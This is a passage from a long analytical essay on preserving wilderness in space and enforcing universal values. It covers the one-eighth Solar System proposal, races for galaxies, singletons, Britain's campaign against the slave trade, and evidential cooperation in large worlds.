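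Psychologists call this *scope insensitivity*. One explanation is that people were paying for the satisfaction of supporting a good cause, which any number of birds would provide. Defenders of the method point out that the questionnaire also gave each number as a percentage of the whole population. The largest was about 2% and the others were less than 1%, so all three may have seemed equally small. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *How Much Is God Worth?* recounts that in 1993 a panel of leading economists convened by a US government agency accepted existence value, but warned that preventing its misuse would take great care.

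### Some wilderness or all of it

Even if the answers reflect real preferences, they don't show what those preferences are. Leopold, an ecologist who began his career in Pinchot's Forest Service, compared wilderness to six vacant lots where children play ball. He wrote that building houses on the first five might count as development, but building on the sixth would be stupidity. On this view, it matters a great deal that some wilderness survives, but the amount matters much less. Someone else may want the whole to stay untouched, and for them all of the loss occurs when the first house is built.

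The table gives the value of leaving different parts of a region alone, where 1 is the most a person could want.

| Part left untouched | Some wilderness exists | As much wilderness as possible | The whole stays untouched |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1% | 1 | 0.01 | 0 |
| 50% | 1 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 99.99% | 1 | 0.9999 | 0 |
| All | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The first and last kinds of value are both flat between 1% and 99.99%, so a survey that compared a 10% reserve with a 50% reserve would find scope insensitivity whichever of the two people held. To learn which one they hold, researchers would have to ask what people would pay for the first small reserve and what they would pay to prevent the first small intrusion.

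### Whether lifeless places have value of their own

As far as anyone knows, most of what people might preserve in space is lifeless, while arguments for intrinsic value on Earth usually rely on life. In *Human Values and Natural Systems*, Rolston (1988) argues that the Earth's ecosystems were producing value long before humans arrived to appreciate it. This supports preserving a barren moon only if geology can produce value too.

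Environmental philosophers often use thought experiments about the last person alive. Suppose this person could shatter Saturn's rings for fun. Many people would think it wrong, even though nobody would be left to miss the rings. But they may only be condemning the person for delighting in pointless destruction. We can check this by imagining that a passing comet does the same damage. Whether they think the comet makes the universe worse would probably tell us whether they believe the rings have value of their own.

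A further difficulty is that lifeless matter is nearly everywhere. If every rock has intrinsic value, building anything destroys some of that value. If only remarkable places have it, someone has to explain what makes a place remarkable, and the usual answers, such as beauty and scientific interest, seem to depend on observers.

The disagreement also affects policy. *Is the Solar System a Wilderness or a Construction Site?* (Likavčan, 2025) contrasts conservationist and constructivist approaches to planetary protection, the practice of keeping spacecraft from contaminating other worlds.

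### Seven-eighths of the Solar System

Existing proposals mostly do not address intrinsic value. Charles Cockell and Gerda Horneck proposed a system of parks on Mars in 2004 and extended the idea to other planetary bodies in 2006. Visitors would leave no waste or spacecraft parts behind, keep to fixed routes and sterilise the outside of their suits and vehicles.

Elvis and Milligan (2019), in *How much of the Solar System should we leave as Wilderness?*, propose limiting development to one-eighth of the Solar System and leaving the rest as wilderness. They use a "thin" idea of wilderness, so people can accept the limit without first agreeing on why lifeless places matter. The limit would still leave a lot to use, since the asteroid belt holds so much iron that an eighth of it would exceed Earth's estimated ore reserves more than a millionfold.

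Their main argument is about growth. If the use of resources grows by 3.5% a year, it doubles every 20 years. Elvis and Milligan calculate that people would reach the one-eighth limit after about 400 years. After that, only three doublings would remain:

- Year 400: one-eighth used
- Year 420: one-quarter used
- Year 440: half used
- Year 460: everything used

The limit therefore gives people 60 years of warning to move to an economy that no longer grows by using more material. At 1% growth they would have about 210 years, and at 10% only about 22. To get 60 years of warning at 10% growth, they would have to stop at about one part in 300.

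The proposal is also flexible about where the reserves should be. Scientific American's *How Wild Should We Let the Solar System Be?* describes trades in which settlers could use more than an eighth of Mars if they protected more of the asteroid belt. A few places, such as the giant canyon Valles Marineris, might always be off-limits. *Mars Environmental Protection* argues that the one-eighth principle is easy to turn into policy and fits how people already value and use places.

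Flexibility suits someone who wants plenty of wilderness, but not someone who wants Mars in particular to stay untouched. The growth argument also changes outside the Solar System, because settlement between galaxies can't keep growing exponentially when nothing travels faster than light. If we ignore the expansion of the universe, a civilisation spreading in all directions at a constant speed would cover half the final distance, and so reach one-eighth of its final volume, halfway through the total time. With exponential growth, only three short doublings would remain after it reached one-eighth.

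### Burning the cosmic commons

Elvis and Milligan assume that people can agree on a limit and keep to it. Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, considers what happens if no one can enforce any limit. In this model, ships called "seeds" travel to "oases" such as star systems, start colonies there and launch more seeds. Nobody enforces property rights in an empty oasis, so the first seed to land gets it.

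1. Suppose each colony at the frontier can produce more than one successful new colony on average.
2. Some colonies can then give up part of this growth for speed, for example by launching sooner.
3. Their descendants pull ahead and become the new frontier.
4. This continues until there is no growth left to give up. Each colony at the frontier then launches many seeds, of which on average only one survives to found another colony.

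Settlers who stop to build a lasting civilisation or to admire a wilderness fall behind, so those who put all their resources into speed end up at the frontier, whatever most settlers want. This holds only if settlers have varied values, colonies act independently and expansion lasts long enough for selection to work.

Hanson compares the result to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves most of the thick trunks. People use up the resources they can exploit quickly and leave largely unused those that take a long time, such as most starlight and gas clouds. The model even allows for a few untouched systems like ours. Someone who only wants some wilderness to exist might find this reassuring.

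But nothing protects these leftovers. Hanson says the most serious omission in his paper may be slower waves of settlers who want what the first wave left behind. A wave moving at less than 79% of the first wave's speed would reach less than half the volume the first wave reached, since 0.79³ is about 0.49. While Hanson was working on the paper, Wei Dai suggested that competition would affect only the borders between regions and might leave their interiors relatively untouched. Hanson doubted that this would last long.

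### Racing for a second galaxy

Wei Dai's toy model is a small version of such a race. Two players each own half a galaxy and compete for a second galaxy, which they split in proportion to what each spends. Each player uses up half of what it owns, because spending one more unit is worthwhile as long as it wins more than one unit of the second galaxy. If A has spent c_A and B has spent c_B, A's part grows at the rate c_B/(c_A + c_B)² per unit spent, which falls to 1 when both have spent 0.25 of a galaxy.

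More players make this worse. If N players start with equal parts of the first galaxy, each burns (N − 1)/N² of the galaxy, so together they burn (N − 1)/N of it, which is 90% for ten players.

Now suppose A wants the second galaxy to stay wild, and values a wild part of it as much as B values a part B can use. A has at least three options.

| What A does | Part of the second galaxy left wild | What A keeps of its own half | B's total |
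|---|---|---|---|
| Abstains | 0 | 0.50 | 1.50 |
| Races, then leaves its winnings alone | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Agrees to let B use a quarter | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.75 |

Abstaining is the worst of the three options for the wilderness, because B can then take the whole galaxy using almost no resources. Racing saves half of it, but A has to use up half its own resources. An agreement saves three-quarters, and B does no worse than in the race. B might hold out for more, but the race would be so destructive that many possible deals would be better for both sides. If A's value is all-or-nothing, all three options fail.

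### Whether speed is cheap

The model assumes that spending more always wins more. Physics partly supports this. A probe at 99% of the speed of light has kinetic energy equal to about six times the energy contained in its mass, and at 99.9%, about 21 times. Over a million light years, the faster probe arrives about 9,100 years sooner. If the first to arrive gets everything, even a small lead may seem worth a lot of fuel.

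Sandberg (2018), in *Space races*, replies that beyond some speed more fuel doesn't help, because dust grains hit a fast probe like bombs and interstellar gas heats it. Reaching that speed takes little fuel compared with the resources available to settlers. By Sandberg's calculation, the mass of one solar system is enough to send more than 5,000 tonnes of probes to each of about 10²² stars at roughly 96% of the speed of light.

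Groups that have reached the speed limit might still send huge numbers of probes as "lottery tickets", and early conflicts could also waste a great deal. Wei Dai makes a similar point about extra colony ships and armed escorts. He adds that if settlers can harvest stars quickly, they will keep finding unclaimed galaxies to race for. But Sandberg's calculation is much more detailed than the toy model, and it makes large-scale burning look avoidable, though not impossible.

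When speed takes few resources, a race wastes less, but people who want wilderness can save less of it. Suppose that in the two-player race, spending more than 0.001 gains nothing. Each player spends that much and ends with 0.999. Because B now loses so little by racing, it will refuse any agreement that gives it less than 0.499 of the second galaxy, so A can save only about half of that galaxy instead of three-quarters.

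Sandberg also finds that if each side can see what the other is doing, the group with more resources gets everywhere first. It sends the same probes to the same places as its rival and uses its extra resources to make them faster. A group with 30% of the resources, facing a single rival with 70%, might therefore get none of the unclaimed galaxies instead of 30% of them. It could still win some through surprise, or by luck once both sides reach the speed limit, but it can't count on saving a wilderness by getting there first.

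### Three kinds of reserve

A group can make a reserve inside its own share, join others in keeping a reserve that everyone respects, or hope that everything stays untouched. Strategy-stealing helps mainly with the first.

The size of a reserve matters while groups are still growing. Suppose two groups start with equal resources, and a group's resources double each period if it reinvests them all. If one group permanently sets aside a tenth of its starting resources and reinvests the rest, it still has about 47% of the total after ten periods. If it instead follows the one-eighth principle and reserves seven-eighths of everything it acquires, it grows by only 12.5% per period. After ten periods it has 3.2 times its original resources, while the other group, having reinvested everything, has 1,024 times, so the first group's share has fallen to 0.3%. A group that wants a large reserve should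 therefore grow first and set land aside later, provided it can still find wild places by then.

A reserve could also be harder to defend than a city. Sandberg assumes that owners can deter invaders by threatening to destroy whatever the invaders came to take. Someone who cares about a wilderness can't make this threat very convincingly, because carrying it out would ruin what they want to protect.

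A reserve that everyone respects could be much larger, and since everyone gives up the same opportunity, nobody falls behind by respecting it. But such a reserve needs lasting agreement. In 1890 Congress protected Yosemite as wilderness, including the Hetch Hetchy valley. San Francisco asked to dam the valley in 1906 and won permission after seven years of argument.

If someone wants everything everywhere to stay untouched, a single defector can prevent it, and that defector could be the person who wants it. Keeping settlers out of a distant galaxy would probably require guards or machines near it. A few patrol stations are compatible with a loose sense of wilderness, just as a ranger's hut doesn't spoil a national park, but in the strict sense the guards would be the first to intrude.

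### Whether leaving something alone preserves it

Krutilla's argument from irreversibility assumes that whoever leaves a canyon alone can still decide its future later. This was roughly true on the Snake River, because nobody could build a dam there without a federal licence. No such authority controls who may use an unclaimed galaxy. If a group leaves one alone and a rival takes it, the group loses both the wilderness and the chance to use the galaxy.

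Even if all of humanity agreed to stay at home, other civilisations might settle the places it had left alone. *The Great Filter* argues that we should expect someone to colonise unused resources over cosmological timescales. Whether this applies to the galaxies we could reach depends on how common civilisations are. Sandberg calculates that if they are rare enough, the expansion of the universe will separate them before they can meet. In that case, human restraint would keep the galaxies we could reach wild. If civilisations are more common, restraint might only change who uses those galaxies, and perhaps delay their use.

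If there is a 60% chance that somebody else will eventually take a galaxy, a conservationist who abstains has only a 40% chance of keeping it wild. Sending a small automated guard could raise that chance, but it would use some local material and might start the race it was meant to prevent. The guard could easily be worthwhile under an additive value. Under the strict value that everything stay untouched, sending the guard is certain to fail, and abstaining succeeds only if every other civilisation abstains too.

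### Unused galaxies as waste

Many people would regard it as a disaster if large parts of the universe were left unused. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* mentions that people might coordinate to leave large parts of space as nature preserves. It gives these preserves "zero value", below the "weak positive value" of personal consumption. By that ranking, the future would become worse if people made a preserve by pooling galaxies they would otherwise have spent on themselves.

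Giving unused galaxies zero value makes sense if only the lives of conscious beings matter. A galaxy with nobody in it contains no happiness, friendship or knowledge, though it could have contained a great deal of all three. Krutilla's argument shows that people's wish for wilderness belongs in an account of their preferences, but it doesn't refute the zero value. By the same reasoning, people must also count everything they give up for wilderness. On a linear view, reserving seven-eighths of all galaxies means giving up seven-eighths of what humanity could achieve.

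Assigning zero value to unused parts of the universe is a moral judgement. People who value wilderness for its own sake will reject it, and so will some who fear that settlement would spread suffering, since for them an empty galaxy may be much better than a badly run one. Someone dividing the universe among different values takes a side if they treat an empty region as wasted.

How much the two sides conflict depends on which kind of wilderness people want. If they only want some to exist, preserving one galaxy would set aside about one part in 20 billion of what is within reach, and even someone who thinks the preserve worthless should agree to it in exchange for almost anything. Preserving the Solar System would take far less and wouldn't prevent settlement elsewhere. Sandberg notes that a small fraction of one solar system could provide probes for every reachable galaxy.

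People who want most of the universe to stay wild have much less to offer in a bargain, but they may still have allies for a very long time. Sandberg cites an argument that most of the value of the universe's resources lies in using them in the far future, and that using them too early could reduce their value by a factor of 10³⁰. Someone who accepts this has a strong reason to leave most galaxies idle for now and to help keep others out of them. The alliance would end when it was time to use the saved resources.

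## Whether universal values push toward a single world authority

Persuasion, joint funding and payment may each fail to win over a few owners. A group that wants a galaxy to stay wild, or wants no suffering anywhere, may conclude that somebody has to force those owners to cooperate. Whoever forced them would have to reach every region and be stronger than anyone there.

*What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a *singleton* as a world order with one decision-making agency at the top, which can fend off every threat to its supremacy and control the main features of its domain, such as taxes and the allocation of territory. A singleton could be a dictatorship, a democratic world republic, or a superintelligent machine that enforces a few background rules and is otherwise almost unnoticeable. But a government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if there were independent space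 colonies within reach.

### The argument for wanting one

1. People with an all-or-nothing value need some condition to hold in every region.
2. Some owners will not meet the condition freely or for payment.
3. Only an authority that reaches every region can make them meet it.

People with such values therefore have a reason to want a world authority.

Premise 2 is very likely true if there are many owners, since a single refusal is enough to make it true. It could be false if everyone came to share the same values. Bostrom would count such a world as a singleton too, because agents with common goals can act as one agency, but it would have little need to force anybody.

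Premise 3 is weaker. A majority that agrees on one rule can sometimes enforce it without forming a government, and a single strong state can sometimes do so while its rivals remain independent. The conclusion also applies only to an authority that enforces the right value. Someone who wants every planet left untouched has no reason to want a world government determined to settle them all.

### Dividing or fighting

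A universal value can change whether a group prefers peace. Suppose two equally strong groups can split all resources or fight over them. Fighting destroys 20% of the resources, and each side has an even chance of winning the rest. If they split the resources, the rival will violate the condition the first group cares about. The table shows what each choice is worth to the first group, ignoring any harm done by the war itself.

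| The group's value | Split | Fight |
|---|---|---|
| Own-share, linear | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Own-share, satisfied by a small share | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Additive, rival's regions worth 0 per unit | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Additive, rival's regions worth −2 per unit | −0.50 | −0.40 |
| All-or-nothing | 0 | 0.50 |

A group with a linear own-share value should fight only if its chance of winning is above 62.5%, but a group with an all-or-nothing value should fight at any odds. Even if it had a 1% chance of winning and the war would destroy 99% of everything, it would value fighting at 0.01 and splitting at zero. A group that needs a small concession from everybody may be very dangerous to its neighbours, even though a group that needs only a small share for itself is very safe.

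An additive value gives much less reason to fight. At even odds, war destroys resources without changing the fraction of the remainder that each side can expect to control. The group gains from war only if it thinks the divided universe is worse than nothing, as in the fourth row, and its whole gain then comes from the destruction.

If the rival has a linear own-share value, the two sides can probably avoid war. The rival would lose 0.10 by fighting, so it should accept any demand by which it would lose less. If keeping its half free of suffering takes a hundredth of that half, or 0.005, the rival should agree to do so. The group then gets what it wants by threatening war, which the rival might reasonably call extortion. Neither side needs a world authority if each can check that the other is keeping the agreement.

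No such concession is possible when two groups hold opposed universal values. Suppose one wants every planet settled and the other wants every planet untouched. Any split is worth nothing to either group, while fighting gives each an even chance of getting everything it wants. Tossing a coin for control of all the planets would give them the same chance without destroying anything, but the loser would still have an army and nothing to gain by honouring the result. The toss would work only if both groups disarmed first or somebody else could enforce it, so even these enemies might agree to create an authority before they know which of them it will serve.

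Probably few people have values this strict. If someone thinks a universe where nearly all regions comply is more than half as good as one where they all do, they should prefer a split that achieves near-total compliance to an even chance of total victory.

### Races that agreement can end, and locusts

In his talk on whether goodness can compete, Carlsmith considers powerful authorities for a different reason: competition might favour bad values. He thinks arms races and wasteful races for territory are the easier part of the problem, because everyone involved would prefer to stop. They need commitments they can trust, which better technology might provide.

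This doesn't work with Carlsmith's "locusts", who value growth and consumption for their own sake. Suppose settlers could burn most of a galaxy to reach the next one 1% faster. A utilitarian and a paperclip maximizer would both want to ban this, since each has another use for the galaxy. The locusts have no other use for it, so they would refuse the ban. They would also refuse to limit weapons, because they like building them.

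In a later interview, ForeCast's *Consciousness and Competition (with Joe Carlsmith)*, Carlsmith adds a case that matters more for universal values. The most efficient political system might exploit its workers and make them suffer. Groups that don't mind the suffering could adopt this system and grow, but a group that wants no suffering anywhere can't copy them without giving up the aim it is competing for.

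The usual response is to stop such agents from arising, or from becoming powerful enough to outgrow everyone else. Carlsmith says this might involve banning the creation of minds with locust-like values and enforcing limits on space settlement, reproduction, technology and military power. He notes that people might want similar controls against sadists, or against weapons that let anyone destroy everything.

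Carlsmith is frightened by these controls. He compares them to the myth of Cronus, who ate his children because of a prophecy that they would overthrow him. People who ask for central control usually imagine the version they would like best, but they might get one that is totalitarian or merely incompetent, or one that protects those in power from newcomers, as guilds and monopolies do. Central control might also not work, because competition happens inside organisations as well as between them. In the interview, he says that ending all competition would take "a kind of fractal totalitarianism", though he adds that people may need to limit only a few kinds, as economies today let firms compete but not use violence.

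He still concludes that the best futures would probably require a good deal of control over competition, at least where locusts are involved. But he has come to dislike the word "locust" because it suggests a pest to exterminate. Many agents would value growth only somewhat more than others do, and he would like bargains to include them wherever possible.

A world shaped by competition might also be less bleak than it sounds. Carlsmith points out that successful locusts would have to be highly intelligent and build excellent spaceships, and we don't know whether such minds would be conscious. Millidge, in *Transcript of Beren Millidge’s Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop*, argues that harsh competition in nature has produced enormous diversity instead of one organism that replaces all the others, partly because most advantages bring diminishing returns. This is good news for people who value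 variety but less reassuring for someone who wants no suffering anywhere, since more kinds of minds and societies mean more places where suffering could occur.

### If space favours defenders

Much of the case for controlling locusts depends on their being able to take other people's territory. Marginal Revolution's *Is space warfare offense-dominant or defense-dominant?* (2026) presents an argument that invaders would be at a serious disadvantage against defenders who are already in place with a galaxy's resources. Equipment at home can launch the invaders' ships, but nothing at the destination will slow them down, so they have to carry fuel for braking. To brake from half the speed of light with an engine whose exhaust leaves at a tenth of the speed of light, a ship has to start with 243 tonnes for every tonne that arrives.

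Unlike an invading force, missiles don't have to brake, so it would be easier to destroy a distant civilisation than to conquer it. Lasers don't have to brake either, but a beam can't change course and would probably miss anything that moves unpredictably. In the discussion of Carlsmith's talk, one participant puts the chance that space favours defenders at about 80%, and so expects unrestrained locusts to reduce the future's value by about 20%. The participant concedes that the most efficient large structures might be too big to dodge attacks, in which case defence would take far more resources.

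If the critics are right, groups with own-share values have little need for a singleton once they have settled their regions. Groups with universal values would have a strong motive to take control early, while everyone still lives close together and nobody has a well-defended galaxy to retreat to. In the earlier example, their chance of winning might be 50% before settlement and close to zero afterwards. Several groups with opposed values could recognize this, which would make the period before settlement especially dangerous.

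Some writers think such fears are exaggerated. *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, a reply to the philosopher Phil Torres, calls Torres's Hobbesian picture of space settlement largely flawed but agrees that any long-term strategy should consider the risk of vast suffering.

### Britain and the Atlantic slave trade

Britain spent decades in the nineteenth century enforcing a universal value on other countries. Kaufmann and Pape (1999), in *Explaining Costly International Moral Action*, call its campaign against the Atlantic slave trade the most expensive international moral effort in modern history. British ships had carried 52% of the enslaved people transported between 1791 and 1805. Parliament banned the trade in 1807, and for the next sixty years Britain bribed, pressed and sometimes forced other countries to end theirs.

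About 5,000 British people died in the campaign, mostly from disease. Kaufmann and Pape put its economic cost at 1.78% of national income a year, although the items in their table add up to 1.95%.

| Source of loss | Percentage of national income per year |
|---|---|
| Navy, diplomacy and courts | 0.05 |
| Compensation to British slaveholders | 0.09 |
| Lost customs revenue | 0.08 |
| Lost slave trade, including supplies to traders | 0.55 |
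| Lost exports to West Africa and the British West Indies | 0.71 |
| Lost sugar shipping | 0.23 |
| Dearer sugar for British consumers | 0.24 |

Enforcement was a tiny part of this cost. About three-quarters came from lost business, much of which went to competitors. Britain's share of world sugar production fell from 55% in 1805 to 15% in 1850. A group that keeps to its own universal value while others don't may lose part of its share in the same way, even if policing the others costs little.

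For a long time the campaign achieved little. Traders still shipped an average of 525,000 people per decade across the Atlantic from 1811 to 1850. Under the law of the sea, Britain needed a treaty with a country before it could search that country's merchant ships in peacetime. It never got treaties with every country, and slave traders changed flags to avoid searches. The United States banned slave imports in 1808 but did almost nothing until 1862 to stop traders from using its flag.

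Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025) describes newer research by the economic historians Yi Jie Gwee and Hui Ren Tan, who find that the naval patrols were at best modestly successful. At their peak, the patrols used more than 14% of the Royal Navy's fleet. They captured some 1,600 ships and freed about 150,000 people, or one for every fourteen whom traders shipped between 1811 and 1850. The trade fell sharply after Brazil, the biggest remaining market, passed a law against it in 1850. Britain had helped bring this about by authorizing its navy in 1845 to seize Brazilian slave ships without Brazil's consent. Cuba followed in 1867, also under British pressure. Kaufmann and Pape credit direct British efforts with ending about 80% of the trade.

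The case counts against premise 3, because Britain was not a singleton. France and the United States could resist it, and there were war scares with the United States in 1841 and Spain in 1853. Yet the Atlantic trade ended. For an additive value, ending it was a great achievement, though a slow one. For someone who wanted no slave trading anywhere, the Indian Ocean trade would also have had to end. According to Portail Esclavage Réunion's *The slave trade*, British patrols in the Indian Ocean freed only about 22,000 people between 1807 and 1888, while the trade there had between 800,000 and more than 2 million victims.

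Britain also used the cause for other ends. Portail Esclavage Réunion says that the blockade of Zanzibar in 1888 and 1889 was meant more to suppress an anticolonial rebellion than to end the slave trade, and that most of the people the navy "freed" ended up in new forms of colonial servitude. *Unanticipated consequences of "humanitarian intervention"* (2010) judges that the campaign against the slave trade largely succeeded in the end, but only after far-reaching corrections of its errors. *Myths and lessons of liberal intervention* concludes that people who want to spread liberal values should use force sparingly, though the alternatives are unlikely to be easy.

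It is hard to say how often a powerful state would do something similar. Gwee and Tan find that moral conviction best explains which members of Parliament voted to keep the patrols. Kaufmann and Pape agree that the motive was moral, but think it had less to do with concern for humanity than with Protestant Dissenters' wish to purify England. Only about 3.5% of adults belonged to the three largest Dissenting churches in 1807, but Dissenters held the balance between the main parties at several points. Kaufmann and Pape suspect that few societies will ever make sacrifices this large purely out of concern for foreigners. A universal value may need luck, such as the Dissenters' position between the parties, to gain a powerful enforcer.

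### An authority with the wrong values

The most obvious objection to a singleton is that it could impose bad values on the whole world. If Britain had ruled the world in 1790, its government would have protected the slave trade. Bostrom describes the risk as putting all our eggs in one basket. When a state goes bad, other states can overtake it, invade it, take in its refugees or set its people a better example, but nothing outside a singleton can do any of this.

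The history of the slave trade only partly supports this objection. Brazil and Cuba stopped under outside pressure, but Britain changed because of its own politics, and Kaufmann and Pape find that foreign campaigners had almost no influence there. A singleton with free elections and dissenting churches might also correct itself, but not if it had permanently settled its values. Bostrom thinks surveillance and mind control might make a singleton stable forever.

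Some people hope that a world ruler with superintelligent advisers would work out what is truly good and then do it. Forethought found that a surprising number of its early readers believed even a dictator would do this. It replies that rulers may not want advice that could overturn their values. Politicians today choose advisers who broadly agree with them and ask how to carry out their programme, and a dictator could do the same with AI.

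How much risk is worth taking depends on the group's values. The group with 30% of the universe, for example, had a total of −0.20 when it weighted suffering at −10 per unit. An authority that ended the suffering and changed nothing else would raise the total to +0.30, but one that filled the whole universe with suffering would lower it to −10. The group should therefore want such an authority only if the chance of this disaster is below about 5%.

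Someone with a strict all-or-nothing value should accept the authority even if the chance of disaster is 99%, because by their standards the present outcome is already worth nothing and more suffering can't make it worse. Hardly anyone who hates suffering would take this gamble, which is good evidence that few people hold the strict value.

The strict value also gives people a reason to want an authority that nobody can remove. If voters can replace the government, they may one day elect one that repeals the rule, and a single lapse would defeat the value. But permanence would also make a mistaken authority disastrous. People with additive values can accept some risk of repeal in return for a chance to correct mistakes.

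### Rules on a single issue

A universal value usually concerns one practice, so its supporters may not need an authority over everything else. They could seek a treaty that bans the practice, a short common law that binds everyone, or an arrangement in which groups inspect one another.

A treaty on one issue requires little of the countries that sign it, but it doesn't bind any others. Slave traders switched to the flags of countries that hadn't signed, which shows how much a few missing signatures can matter. Inspections also cause resentment. In 1831 Britain and France agreed to search each other's ships, but the French public came to see this as a cover for British control of the seas, and in 1845 Britain had to agree to suspend the arrangement.

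Where inspections are possible, they can deter violations without finding every one. Suppose an owner gains 1 unit from a forbidden practice if undetected and loses 20 if caught. Complying is then better for the owner if the chance of being caught is above 1 in 21, or about 5%. This deters owners who find the practice convenient, but not those who want the suffering more than anything they could lose. Inspectors would have to find those owners early enough to stop them.

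Bostrom describes a moral code that could spread without a central government. Its followers favour other followers, so once enough people have joined and can check on one another, outsiders gain by joining too. He would call the result a singleton if the code were detailed enough to coordinate the whole world's behaviour. A code that forbids only one practice might not be detailed enough.

Outside pressure can also change what people believe. Forethought gives the example of the Mormon Church. Under intense pressure from the US government, the church's president announced a divine revelation, and the church gave up polygamy in 1890. Most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy. If the same happened with a ban on causing suffering, the ban would need less enforcement over time.

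A common law with its own enforcers is harder to keep narrow. To stop every violator of even a minimal law, the enforcers have to be stronger than any owner, and enforcers that strong could impose other rules as well. Dividing that power among several groups would help, though each might then wait for another to act. In the ForeCast interview, Carlsmith finds it plausible that most groups could bargain with one another and act together against the few that refuse, much as states deal with North Korea today.

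Supporters of a narrow rule might find allies among people who care only about their own share. *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* argues that any of a very large number of independent star systems could eventually set off a galaxy-wide catastrophe, such as vacuum decay, and that preventing this would require an extremely demanding system of government. If so, even people who care only about their own share need some inspection of every star system. The same inspectors could also look for suffering, if the owners agreed.

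Hear This Idea's *Guive Assadi on Whether Humanity Will Choose Its Future* discusses three ways to avoid a future shaped by competition instead of choice: world government, strong global coordination, and an advantage for defenders. People with own-share values could be content with any of them. An advantage for defenders does little by itself for people with universal values, so they have to rely on world government or coordination.

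For an additive value, coordination looks much better. If narrow rules stopped 99% of the suffering in the 30% example, a singleton that stopped the remaining 1% would add only 0.005 to the total. This gain would not be worth an extra 1-in-2,000 chance that the singleton fills the universe with suffering. The case for a singleton is strong only if narrow rules would fail badly or if the value is nearly all-or-nothing.

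### How far an authority can reach

Even a singleton can't act faster than light. The Milky Way is roughly 100,000 light years across. If the authority sits at the centre and somebody at the edge breaks a rule, the news takes about 50,000 years to arrive, and a response takes at least as long. For the Andromeda galaxy, 2.5 million light years away, the round trip would take at least 5 million years.

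The authority could instead send enforcers along with the settlers. The enforcers would have to act on their own judgement, and the authority would have to trust them not to change over millions of years. If it later discovered a mistake in the rule, the correction would take millions of years to arrive. The authority could make the enforcers almost impossible to alter, which would protect the rule from drift but also preserve any error in it.

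One participant in the discussion of *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* notes that in 100 to 150 billion years the expansion of the universe will cut off our Local Group of galaxies from everything beyond it. Bostrom allows for many singletons in the universe, each too far from the others to affect them. Some galaxies are already too distant for anything sent from Earth to ever reach, so no authority founded here can stop any suffering there.

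## Cooperation with agents beyond causal reach

Most galaxies are out of reach, but someone who wants there to be no suffering anywhere presumably wants none there either.

### How far anyone can reach

The space between distant galaxies is expanding at an accelerating rate, so light leaving Earth today will never reach most of them. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, calls the region we can still affect the *affectable universe*. Its radius is 16.5 billion light years, compared with 46.4 billion for the observable universe. It contains 20 billion galaxies, less than 5% of the roughly 400 billion in the observable universe, and about three of the galaxies inside it become unreachable every year. Settlers travelling at a tenth of the speed of light could reach only a thousandth as much matter as those travelling at nearly the speed of light.

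Even within this region, most settlers could never report back. A ship that travels more than half the radius can't return or send a signal home, so round trips are possible to only about 2 billion galaxies. *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization* (2022) compares settling the region beyond such a limit to settling the inside of a black hole.

Ord's figures assume that the universe's expansion will keep accelerating, which some recent measurements call into question. The Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI), a survey of millions of galaxies, has found signs that dark energy, the unknown cause of the acceleration, changes over time. *Everyone wants something better than ΛCDM* (2025) reports that the evidence exceeds three standard deviations, but *Did DESI DR2 truly reveal dynamical dark energy?* (2025) argues that it isn't robust. Under the assumptions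 of one model in *Evolving dark energy after DESI* (2026), there is a 94% probability that the expansion will eventually stop and reverse. If it does, cosmologists would have to recalculate how far we can reach.

Galaxies probably also continue well beyond the observable universe, perhaps without end. Nobody here can tax, pay or police anyone who lives there. The remaining possibility is evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL). This means cooperating with distant agents, whom one can't affect, because one's own choice is evidence of what similar agents choose.

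### A letter to twenty people

Oesterheld's *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (2017) introduces the idea with a game adapted from the writer Douglas Hofstadter. Twenty people who can't communicate each receive a letter asking them to choose whether to cooperate or defect. Cooperating gives each of the other 19 people $2, and defecting gives the defector $5. Everyone cares only about their own money, but the letter says that Hofstadter chose them because they think about such problems in similar ways.

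| | The 19 others cooperate | The 19 others defect |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | $38 | $0 |
| You defect | $43 | $5 |

You get $5 more by defecting, whatever the others do. *Causal decision theory*, which counts only what an action causes, therefore recommends defecting. If all 20 people reason this way, each gets $5 instead of $38.

*Evidential decision theory* recommends the action with the best expected result, given that you take it. Suppose each of the others is 80% likely to make the same choice as you. You can then expect $30.40 if you cooperate and $12.60 if you defect. Cooperating has the higher expected payoff whenever each of the others is at least 14 percentage points more likely to cooperate if you cooperate than if you defect, even though your letter has no effect on theirs.

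On Earth, people usually have better evidence about one another than their own choices provide, so Oesterheld thinks this reasoning seldom matters here. It could matter a great deal in a very large universe:

1. The universe contains vast numbers of civilisations that can't affect one another.
2. Some of their members think about problems like this one in much the same way as we do, so our choices are evidence about theirs.
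3. Many of them have different values from ours, and care to some extent about what happens in other regions, including ours.
4. Each can sometimes help the others' values a lot at little cost to its own.
5. If we help in such cases, we get evidence that similar agents elsewhere help too, and some of them will be helping our values.

For example, one agent cares only about reducing suffering and lives where very little suffering is left. It could reduce suffering by one more unit, or build a happy society full of art and science that distant agents would value at 100 units. Far away, an art lover lives where art is plentiful but there are also wars and suffering animals, and she could reduce this suffering with little sacrifice. If the two reason alike, each achieves more of what it values when both promote what the other values.

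### Acting on a compromise

Oesterheld argues that the cooperators should all try to maximize the same weighted sum of their utility functions, with nobody giving their own values extra weight. If each favours its own values even slightly, each will sometimes take a small benefit for itself instead of giving a larger one to somebody else, which leaves them all worse off. Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, proves that cooperators must all maximize the same weighted sum to reach an outcome that can't be improved for one without making another worse off.

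Choosing the weights is harder because utility has no natural unit. Multiplying all of an agent's utilities by 100 doesn't change the agent's choices, but it gives the agent 100 times as much influence on the sum. One remedy is to rescale everyone's utilities by a common rule, such as making them vary by the same amount. Treutlein objects that this can leave some agents worse off than if nobody had compromised. Treutlein prefers the Nash bargaining solution, the formula used to divide Ana's and Ben's resources, because distant agents might arrive at it independently.

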